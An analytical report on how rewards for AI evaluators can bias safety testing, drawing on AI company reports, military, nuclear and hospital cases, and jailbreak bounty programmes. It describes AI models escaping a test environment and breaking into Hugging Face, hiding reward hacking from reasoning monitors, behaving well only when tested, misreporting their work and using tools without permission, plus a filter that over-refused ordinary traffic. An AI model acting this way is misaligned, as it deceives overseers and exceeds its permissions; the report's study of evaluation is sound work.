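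By 2026 the leading companies had moved some way towards reporting both their models' dangerous abilities and the robustness of their safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers the two in separate chapters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cyber evaluations in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to test the risks fully. During those evaluations, the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Testing a model without its safeguards is more informative but also more dangerous, so an evaluator who gets a bonus when models pass has another defensible reason not to do it.

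The timing of tests raises a similar problem. In 2025 the Financial Times reported claims that OpenAI was running many of its safety tests on earlier versions of its models, not the versions it released. Testing early leaves time to fix problems, but it doesn't show what the model learns afterwards.

### Where to set the threshold

A test score means little without a threshold for what is too high, and Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies seldom explain how they set theirs. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It had given o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI described one as close to saturation, meaning o3 did so well that the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its threshold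 but did not explain what result would have put it above.

The cyber tests had the same gap. OpenAI said its models weren't dangerous because they could not sufficiently succeed at professional-level hacking challenges, but Deep Research solved 70% of them, and the company didn't specify what would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological abilities and published results from six multiple-choice tests, but didn't compare them with human scores. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones it based its decision on. Stein-Perlman considers at least two of them absurd.

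High thresholds can be defensible because most tests consist of short, tidy tasks, and a model that does well on them may still be little use to someone working alone for months in an improvised laboratory. Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details of biological tests. But a company can still write down, before it sees the scores, what result would change its mind. Stein-Perlman thinks this should be easy. It would also greatly reduce the bonus's influence, because an evaluator who sets the threshold after a trial run can put it just above the model's score and give plausible reasons for it.

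A company can also leave itself room to lower its requirements. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a clause that lets it adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk model, and critics quoted by Fortune singled that clause out. OpenAI answered that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A rival's release may reduce the benefit of OpenAI holding back its own model, but it doesn't change whether that model is dangerous. An evaluator should be able to report the danger without first checking what competitors are doing.

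### When to stop

The evaluator gets a clean result with four days to spare and stops testing. If the result had been bad, the evaluator would have reported it, the builders would have changed the model, and the evaluator would have tested it again. Each step is reasonable, but together they mean testing tends to continue after a failure and end after a pass.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (the long report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with its first detailed assessment of how well a model's behaviour matched its makers' intentions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to how the company seemed to have used its tests. In this reading of the card, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to guide further training, and released a version once enough of the tests came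 out well. Any model released this way will have passed, including one that has learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or one that recognises the tests and behaves well in order to be released.

Testing repeatedly until a model passes could make the pass much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, one clean result from a test that catches nine dangers in ten lowered the chance of danger from 30% to about 4%. Now suppose the company tests up to five versions and releases the first that passes, and that the changes between them don't fix the underlying problem. A dangerous model then has a 41% chance of slipping through, and the chance of danger after a pass is about 15%. With twenty versions it is about 27%, close to the original 30%. The true figures will be lower because successive versions resemble one another, so their results are not independent. If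 the changes do fix the problem, a later pass is good news, but the test result alone doesn't show whether they did.

People who had worked on the assessment disputed this description of their work. They said they had not trained the model on data closely matching a fixed set of alignment tests, and had not worked very hard to make it pass. Many of their methods also let testers look for new kinds of bad behaviour as they went. One of them conceded that this doesn't remove the problem, because a company can keep training until its best testers can no longer provoke bad behaviour. Another said the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was severe enough to be worth delaying the launch. The respondents also stressed that the assessment was never meant as proof that the model was safe. The case for releasing the model rested on its limited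 abilities, and one co-author had felt nervous while writing the assessment and hoped readers would decide for themselves whether to feel the same.

That reply answers part of the criticism, but it also shows which decision a reward would influence. Deciding whether a problem is "worth delaying the launch" means weighing it against the downsides of delay, and a launch bonus gives the tester a personal financial reason to avoid delay.

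One remedy is to keep some tests away from the people training the model and run them only at the end. Anthropic's staff did something like this informally by paying more attention to tests that had not influenced training, though they hadn't set any aside completely. A test can no longer serve this purpose if the model fails it and the company uses the result to fix the model, because the test has then become part of training.

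The practice that worried nostalgebraist has become more important since then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans to run more evaluations and use the findings to improve training, and the company now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Finding problems early is better than finding them at the end, but it leaves fewer tests that haven't already been used in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes monitoring models during internal use and public release, so the company does not rely on a pass alone.

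### How to read an unclear result

Suppose a model helps a volunteer through four of the five hardest steps in a laboratory procedure. The evaluator can call this a warning, because four is a lot, or a pass, because making a weapon requires all five. Google DeepMind reasoned the second way when it cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not "consistently or completely" get users through the main bottlenecks.

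How a company interprets a test can also change from one model to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one of its biology tests had become too easy and that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models didn't mention that judgement and only stated that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but a reader comparing the two reports can't tell whether it did.

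A company can settle some of these cases in advance by deciding who has to prove what. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system for models in training, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an alert of the most serious kind is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra works similarly for evaluations. Under such a rule, a bonus for passing gives the evaluator a reason to investigate an unclear score, but also to interpret the results as reassuring.

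### Weak tests and the reasons for them

These criticisms are good evidence that companies tested some models poorly or explained the results badly, but much weaker evidence that rewards were the cause. None of the critics had information about how the testers were paid or promoted, and there are plenty of other explanations. Elicitation is difficult, and testing teams have too little time. The Financial Times wrote in the same 2025 report that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check one major model. A small team that has to assess biology, hacking and AI research in that time will test less thoroughly, whatever its bonus depends on.

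The direction of the errors looks more suspicious, because Stein-Perlman's examples of bad elicitation all made models look safer than they were. If testers were merely overworked, one might expect them to overestimate a model's abilities about as often as they underestimated them. But Stein-Perlman admits to picking the examples selectively, and honest mistakes in elicitation, such as a broken tool or a confusing instruction, nearly always make a model look less capable than it is.

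Comparing testers with different stakes in the result is more promising. METR, which gained nothing from Claude scoring low, reported 0.51 where Anthropic reported 0.21. But METR also specialises in this sort of testing, so skill could explain the gap as easily as motive. More comparisons may follow, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in four outside organisations to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It would also help to know whether a company gets better performance from a model on the benchmarks it advertises than on those that could delay a release. The same engineers, tools and model would be available for both, so a large gap would be hard to attribute to lack of skill.

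Companies don't always want low scores, either. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that alarming results attract press attention and can also help the developer, because a warning that a model is frighteningly good at hacking is also a claim that the model is highly capable. Leicht thinks this pushes evaluators towards dramatic demonstrations of what a model could do in principle and away from careful measurements of how often it would do it. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in half of them. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity may have taken some courage, but it also made the product look impressive. A company may want its model to look both powerful and safe, and its evaluators may feel pressure to supply both findings.

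### What happened when Google penalised the wrong thing

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from training an AI model. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Models sometimes use shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning.

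Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that included a penalty on the model's reasoning and was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

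If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the telltale features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A manager who judged progress by how often the model discussed cheating would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the cheating had got worse.

The same thing could happen in an office. A company that makes life harder for testers whenever they record a problem will probably see fewer recorded problems. But employees differ from a model in training. Training adjusts the model after a great many graded attempts and strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not anything in the model resembles a decision to conceal. An evaluator gets a bonus perhaps once a year. Evaluators also have professional pride, colleagues who would notice if they hid a problem, and some fear of being responsible for a disaster.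 But they can work out what a bonus rewards without trial and error, and they can coordinate with each other.

Wang and Huang's model is about AI systems, but it can also illustrate how much conscience might matter in people. In the model, λ measures how far an agent follows the score instead of the real goal. The agent values all work at 1 − λ of its true worth, and adds λ times the reward if the work is scored. Suppose a job has two equally important halves, only one of which is rewarded, at its true worth. Suppose also that the results of each half grow with the square root of the effort, so extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains. Ideally the agent would divide its time equally. With λ at 0.5 it spends 80% of its time on the rewarded half, and with λ at 0.1 about 55%. Both agents favour the rewarded half, but the second does most of what its employer wanted. Wang and Huang point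 out that engineers can often calculate in advance how an AI reward system will distort behaviour, because they can inspect it, whereas employers can rarely do this with a human contract. Google's accident is therefore a reason to expect some distortion among staff who are rewarded for passes, but not a reason to expect as much.

### What pass targets do well

The best argument for pass targets is that without them bad results may have no consequences. Leicht complains that evaluators often publish alarming findings without recommending for or against release, that the company releases the model anyway, and that everyone gets used to this. A target makes someone responsible for acting on the findings. If a safeguards team has to get the rate of successful attacks below an agreed level before launch, its manager will ask about progress every week, and the engineers will get the time and computing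 power they need. Paying that team for reaching the target makes sense if someone else measures the rate.

A target also gives everyone a standard to debate in advance, as Stein-Perlman asked for. A company will find it harder to explain away a bad score if it has already written down what counts as one. Fixed targets encourage people to train for the test, but letting senior staff reach an overall judgment from all the evidence gives a company under pressure to launch even more room to persuade itself that the model is safe.

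A target can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI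 Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

People inside OpenAI looked for bad behaviour, found it and reported it, and OpenAI gave up a launch as a result. This is strong evidence against the most cynical view, that internal tests are only for show. It also shows that a company can set a standard and enforce it even when the new model is better than the last one at most of what customers pay for.

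The public accounts don't cover how OpenAI rewards the researchers who raised the concerns. Their bonuses may depend on launches, on findings or on neither, and nobody outside the company knows whether the episode helped or hurt their careers. OpenAI has not published the scores it would have accepted or explained whether it set them before the tests. The timing also makes the case unusual. Six weeks earlier, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had announced that it was tightening its standards and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, so its leaders had strong reasons to listen to bad news that month, regardless of how the testers were rewarded.

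Customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. People don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work and uses services they never approved, so the company had commercial as well as safety reasons to address these faults. A model that behaved well for almost everyone but gave real help to the rare user who wanted to make a pathogen would be a harder test of whether testers at the same company report what they find.

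## What happened when other fields rewarded clean records

Outsiders rarely learn what AI companies pay and promote their testers for, so they can seldom link a weak test to a reward. Government investigators have had better access to some other organisations that rewarded clean records. The US Air Force promoted missile officers partly for perfect test scores. Guards at a nuclear site worked for a contractor whose fee depended on its performance, and about a fifth of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. A fourth case, a study of hospital wards, involved no financial reward, but some nurses had reason to fear admitting a mistake. None of these cases is a controlled experiment like the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat discussed later, so most of the evidence about causes is correlation or an investigator's judgement.

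### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana stand ready to launch 150 nuclear missiles. In 2014 each of them took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that test scores had in some cases been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who weren't. In NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014), a lieutenant at another missile base recalled hearing in his first year that a 90 made him "a D student".

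A competent officer can pass such tests honestly but can't keep up a perfect record. Someone with a 95% chance of knowing each answer will pass about 94% of tests but get every question right on only 21%. The chance of three perfect scores in a month is about 1%.

Missile officers cheated on their tests by texting each other the answers. Investigators traced the practice from November 2011 to November 2013 and found four officers at the centre of it. They examined 88 cases at a base with roughly 200 missile officers, and substantiated 79. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 28 of the 79 had both sent and received answers, 39 had only received them and four had only sent them. Three had asked for answers but not received any, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it.

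Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who headed the command responsible for the missiles, said none of the officers who cheated had needed the answers to pass. The results of a retest of the whole missile force fit his claim: 97 of the first 100 officers passed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The cheating was harmful because it made the scores useless to commanders who wanted to know where each officer was weak. Wilson also said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying their weaknesses and working on them.

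Agents investigating illegal drugs discovered the cheating by accident when they searched some officers' phones and found test answers. Two years of constant testing and inspection had not exposed it. Many people could have reported it earlier. *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, an Associated Press article, quotes a survey in which 60.2% of the missile officers who responded agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour. The investigators concluded that leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning the ways officers helped each other get them.

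The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and the wing commander resigned. It kept the 90% pass mark but stopped recording individual scores, and it gave more weight in promotions to how crews perform in a launch simulator.

The investigators judged that promotion pressure caused the cheating. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of officers whose careers didn't depend on scores. The Air Force found no cheating at the other two missile bases, which had the same culture of perfection. But it relied on asking officers there what they knew, and former officers told NPR that people had cheated at one of those bases too. Wilson said the scandal would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) also blames the Air Force's neglect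 of its missile force over nearly 25 years, which it says the official explanation left out.

Malmstrom's staff both wrote and took the tests, much as an AI company designs the evaluations that its own models must pass. The Air Force's remedy of recording only passes and failures would be less useful to an AI company. It removes the reward for turning a 95 into a 100, which helps when nearly everyone can honestly reach the pass mark of 90. When a model is close to a danger threshold, the pressure is to get it to pass at all, and hiding the exact score would make it harder to see how close the model came to the threshold.

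### Guards who had seen the attack plan

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers. In 2003 each exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site relied mainly on computer simulations and used live exercises to check a few of the simulations.

On 26 June 2003 the guards fought off four mock attacks. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the site manager became suspicious. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the participating guards had watched simulations of the same four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded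 that nobody should rely on the test results.

The exercise was supposed to supply realistic data for the site's security plan. If the guards had won fairly, the Energy Department might have learned that its simulations were too pessimistic. After the leak, it couldn't tell whether the guards won because they were better than expected or because they had inside information.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had reportedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, parked trucks where the guards could use them as cover, and swapped in the best-prepared people. Some guards had allegedly removed the batteries from the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots, or smeared its sensors with mud or Vaseline, so they could keep fighting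 after being "killed".

The evidence for this part of the case is weaker. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute their accounts, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. The two also said that training and exercises both concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard could mistake good preparation for a tip-off. AI developers face a similar ambiguity when they train a model to refuse the kinds of requests that testers are likely to try.

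The evidence of a link to money is weaker still. The guards' employer, Wackenhut, earned a fee that depended on its performance evaluation, but the inspectors didn't show that anyone had leaked a scenario to protect that fee. They recommended that the department consider the affair when setting the fee. They also questioned whether Wackenhut should help plan exercises in which its own staff were the defenders, and called for stronger barriers between the two jobs. The department's nuclear security agency agreed with the recommendations and began making corrections.

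Nine years later another test leaked at Y-12. After a security breach in July 2012, the department sent inspectors to examine the guards' knowledge and skills. The DOE Office of Inspector General examined the leak in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). According to the trade report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid" and said they hadn't noticed the heading that identified it as the test key. The inspector general doubted the claim that nobody had meant to cheat but couldn't disprove it.

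AI companies could copy the way the 2003 leak was discovered. The site manager had the result predicted before the exercise, and investigated when the actual result was unexpectedly good. Evaluators could likewise write down the score they expect on a dangerous-capability evaluation, based on the model's other abilities, and investigate a surprisingly low score as carefully as a surprisingly high one. They could also establish what happened more easily than the guards' inspectors could, because computers can log every step of a test and an outsider can run it again. But the logs help only if somebody reads them. In 2000, Y-12 bought new laser equipment that could reconstruct each participant's movements and expose some kinds of tampering, but nobody used it for this in either of the two exercises the inspectors reviewed.

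### Bonuses for injury-free periods

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The explosion doesn't show that the bonuses did harm, since bad management may have been responsible. Members of Congress were concerned more generally that many injuries were going unreported, and asked for a review of how such rewards affect reporting.

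*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, distinguished two kinds of reward. Rate-based programmes reward workers for low numbers of reported injuries, for instance with $100 for everyone who has no reported injury that year. Behaviour-based programmes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. From a survey covering 2010, GAO estimated that 22% of manufacturers had a rate-based programme and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Almost three-quarters of the rate-based programmes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries.

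People may hide injuries to keep a bonus. Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought they did, especially when the injury was minor and the reward large. They expected more hiding when a whole team lost its reward over one member's injury, because colleagues would pressure the injured person to keep quiet. A launch bonus shared across an AI company could put the same pressure on an evaluator with bad news.

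The research was less conclusive than the experts' opinions. GAO found six studies of safety rewards published between 2001 and 2011, only two of which covered reporting.

| Study | Reward | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2005 | Rate-based | No effect on reporting |
| Lauver and Lester, 2007 | Behaviour-based | No effect on reporting |
| Ludwig and colleagues, 2001 | Behaviour-based | Inconclusive effect on safe practices |
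| Alavosius and colleagues, 2009 | Both, combined | Lower injury rate |
| Gangwar and Goodrum, 2005 | Both, combined | Lower injury rate, but only for a short time |
| Hinze, 2002 | Both, compared | Lower injury rate with behaviour-based rewards, no effect from rate-based ones |

The two studies of reporting asked workers for their impressions, which may not match what people actually report. Researchers would ideally compare company records with workers' medical records, but they rarely have access to those. So the belief that injury bonuses suppress reports rested mainly on expert judgement, and the little direct evidence was against it.

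There is better evidence about a related policy, drug testing after accidents. Morantz and Mas studied a large retail chain that used it and found signs that it discouraged employees from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. Reporting an injury there had immediate drawbacks for the injured person.

Hinze's result is the best evidence in GAO's review that a well-designed bonus can reduce real harm. Recorded injuries can fall because fewer people get hurt or because fewer people report it, and the study didn't separate the two. But a worker whose bonus depends on suggesting improvements keeps the bonus after reporting a cut hand, so a fall in recorded injuries is easier to believe under that kind of reward. Still, this is only one study, and GAO thought all six in its review had limitations that made it unsafe to generalise from them. An AI company could try the equivalent by rewarding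 testers for trying a new line of attack or documenting a gap in the test plan, whether or not the model fails.

Clients can create the same incentive as employers. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential clients had asked for their injury figures had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of the rest. This is only a correlation, and clients may ask more often in dangerous industries, where such programmes may be more common anyway. But it suggests that publishing a count can encourage companies to manage it.

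Government inspections added to the pressure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces for the federal government, uses injury records to choose which sites to visit and exempts some employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspection. In June 2011 it barred employers in its main exemption scheme from running rate-based programmes, though officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their participants were still breaking the new policy. In March 2012 it warned that programmes that discouraged injury reporting might violate whistleblower and record-keeping rules. GAO recommended extending the June 2011 policy to OSHA's other voluntary schemes, and OSHA agreed to issue similar guidance.

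An injured worker suffers personally, which gives them some reason to report the injury despite the bonus, but if an evaluator overlooks a model's ability to help with a biological attack, the harm will almost certainly fall on other people. Texas City also shows the danger of relying on a count of common, minor problems. A refinery could have very few cut hands and still be close to an explosion, and a model that seldom gives rude or careless answers could still have a universal jailbreak.

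### More recorded errors on better-led wards

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to show that hospital wards with better leadership and teamwork made fewer medication errors. The study covered eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units in a survey.

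The results ran the wrong way. Units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The rates varied about tenfold, from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days. (The figures include mistakes that could have harmed a patient but didn't.)

Edmondson's explanation was that staff on well-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed errors. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. The manager of the most open unit considered it essential not to punish people for mistakes. A nurse in the most authoritarian unit, who had hurt a patient, described being made to feel "on trial".

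Errors that the investigators learned of only through voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If good managers had simply presided over more mistakes, the second correlation should have been high too. With only eight units, though, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

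This is all correlation, and Edmondson acknowledged that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. It also tested no change in how managers treated mistakes. What it does establish is that a recorded count depends on two unknowns:

recorded failures = real failures × share that people find and report.

Suppose four AI companies each test a model.

| Company | Real failures | Share found and reported | Recorded failures |
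|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| C | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| D | 10 | 10% | 1 |

A and B look identical, although B's model has three times as many failures. A prize for the lowest count would go to D, whose testers miss or hide nearly everything, while C would come last because it tested a bad model honestly. A prize for the highest count would go to C, and A's equally thorough testers would get nothing because they had a better model to test. The count is useful only when someone has independent information about one of the other two columns.

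Later hospital research linked better safety conditions to fewer reported errors in some cases and more in others. The systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe studied 78 nursing units in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*. As summarised in *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, units with stronger safety habits, such as discussing mistakes and how to prevent them, later reported fewer errors. But where those habits were weak, units that trusted their manager reported more. The most likely explanation is that good habits prevent errors and trust makes staff more willing to report the ones that remain, so a hospital that improves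 both may see its count rise, fall or stay the same. A 2025 review, *Psychological safety and patient safety*, warns that either a high or a low reporting rate can be a good or bad sign.

A safety manager at an AI company would have the same trouble interpreting a sudden rise in recorded failures. Staff might have started reporting failures they used to leave out, after the company promised not to blame them for delays, or a new training method might have made the model worse. Companies often make both changes in the same month, so the manager may not be able to tell which one caused the rise.

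Counts are even harder to interpret when failures are rare. Drug errors are common enough for a hospital to compare wards after six months. But suppose a good red team finds an average of one universal jailbreak a year, and the discoveries are independent of each other. It will find none in about 37% of years, and its record for those years will look the same as that of a team that did no testing.

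## How AI companies pay outsiders to break their safeguards

Besides employing red teams, some AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders only if they break a safeguard. These outsiders have no product launch to protect, so a bounty is about as close as a company can get to rewarding people purely for finding failures.

The practice is recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, although bounties for ordinary software bugs were common. However, Anthropic already had an invitation-only programme for its released models, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, and in August 2024 it announced a new one for safeguards it had not yet released.

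The company still decides what outsiders may attack, who may try and what counts as success. Those rules can affect the search for flaws as much as the size of the prize does.

### The rules of a bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of its coding tool Codex. The same model's answers in ChatGPT were out of scope, so the bounty gave entrants no financial reason to look for flaws there.

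OpenAI limited who could take part, inviting people from a vetted list and considering applications from others. Vetting is prudent when the questions concern biological weapons, and it helps keep out the AI-written reports that have flooded some open software bounties. But it can also exclude talented people who lack the expected credentials. The top performer in the original contest run by Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests AI models, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

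Entrants had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions, starting from a fresh chat and without setting off the company's moderation. A single prompt that works on everything is especially dangerous because one skilled person can write it and give it to many unskilled ones. But an attacker working alone would be willing to use five prompts. The previous year's contest, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $10,000 to the first team that got all the questions answered with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 contest had no such prize and left any reward for partial success to OpenAI's discretion.

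When a tester submits evidence of an apparent success, somebody has to verify it. In Anthropic's 2024 programme, HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, did this. Its staff used Claude to mark the answers, and entrants had to supply message records that proved the answers were genuine. Entrants then learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker would get less help, because a novice can't easily tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. But testers might also exploit flaws in the marking scheme instead of breaking the safeguard.

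Once the company verifies a flaw, it pays the person who reported it, fixes the flaw if it can, and decides what anyone may say about it. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

### Ten forbidden questions

The most fully documented of these programmes tested a prototype filter that Anthropic had built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied. An earlier Claude model scored most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic then invited 405. Of those, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filter at least three times. Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with the filter in place. An answer counted if it earned at least half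 the marks of a typical answer from a model without safety training.

The participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers set aside 28, mostly because they were off topic. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining reports.

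One report appeared to be a complete success, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how the company had connected the filter to the model. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the filter itself. An attacker could still have exploited the mistake, and exposing it was one of the bounty's most useful results.

The test made the filter look better than it was in one respect, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell. Anthropic later built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, but the 183 participants had not attacked that version.

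The marking scheme, on the other hand, made the filter look a little worse than it was. Anthropic was paying for marks, and Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguard. Some answers, for example, earned marks for their length but would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

### What the testers earned

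Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter public account, mentions a reward of up to $15,000 for discovering a universal jailbreak, which sounds like a single prize. Participants spent at least 3,000 hours in total. If there had been only one prize and someone had won it, it would have come to at most $5 per hour, or about $3 at the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours.

Anthropic's actual terms were better, offering up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. The company paid $95,000 in all, more than six times the advertised maximum, although nobody strictly won the contest. That included almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about hours worked. The total comes to about $20 an hour at the central estimate of hours worked, and between $13 and $29 across the researchers' range of uncertainty.

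Paying for partial success keeps people working when they doubt they can win the full prize. It also encourages them to start with the easy questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If the payment rose evenly with each question answered, a participant who answered the five easiest would get $7,500. But a filter that blocks answers to the other five may still stop someone from completing a weapon. A company could pay more for the hard questions, but it would have to know beforehand which ones were hard.

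Experienced security consultants can earn several times the average of $20 an hour elsewhere, without the risk of earning nothing. Many participants presumably joined for the challenge, for the reputation or out of concern about AI. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives, since an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to earn the payment.

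### What an unclaimed prize proves

Suppose each hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. So 3,000 hours without finding one is fairly good evidence that similar people using similar methods would need more than 1,000 hours on average. With 4,720 hours, the same reasoning gives a figure of almost 1,600 hours.

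A thousand hours is a lot for a hobbyist, but five people working full-time could put in that much time in five weeks. An unclaimed prize can therefore show that a safeguard would stop casual attackers without showing whether it would stop a determined group.

Treating all hours as equal also makes the safeguard look stronger than it may be. The 183 participants spent an average of about 26 hours each, so they might never find an attack that takes one specialist 200 hours of continuous work. A participant who did find something very valuable also wouldn't have to hand it over for $15,000.

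Anthropic's next test shows how quickly a clean record can end. From 3 to 10 February 2025 it let the public attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. (It also reports that 339 people passed the first question, so the count may leave out those who tried and failed at once.)

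For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants or teams did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break its safeguard.

The prize money may have helped. The challenge began without a prize, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to answer every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The successes came three or four days later. By then the participants had also had more time to learn from their failures, so nobody can tell how much the prizes helped.

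The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have spotted repeated attacks and responded. But participants had only seven days, a limit real attackers don't face.

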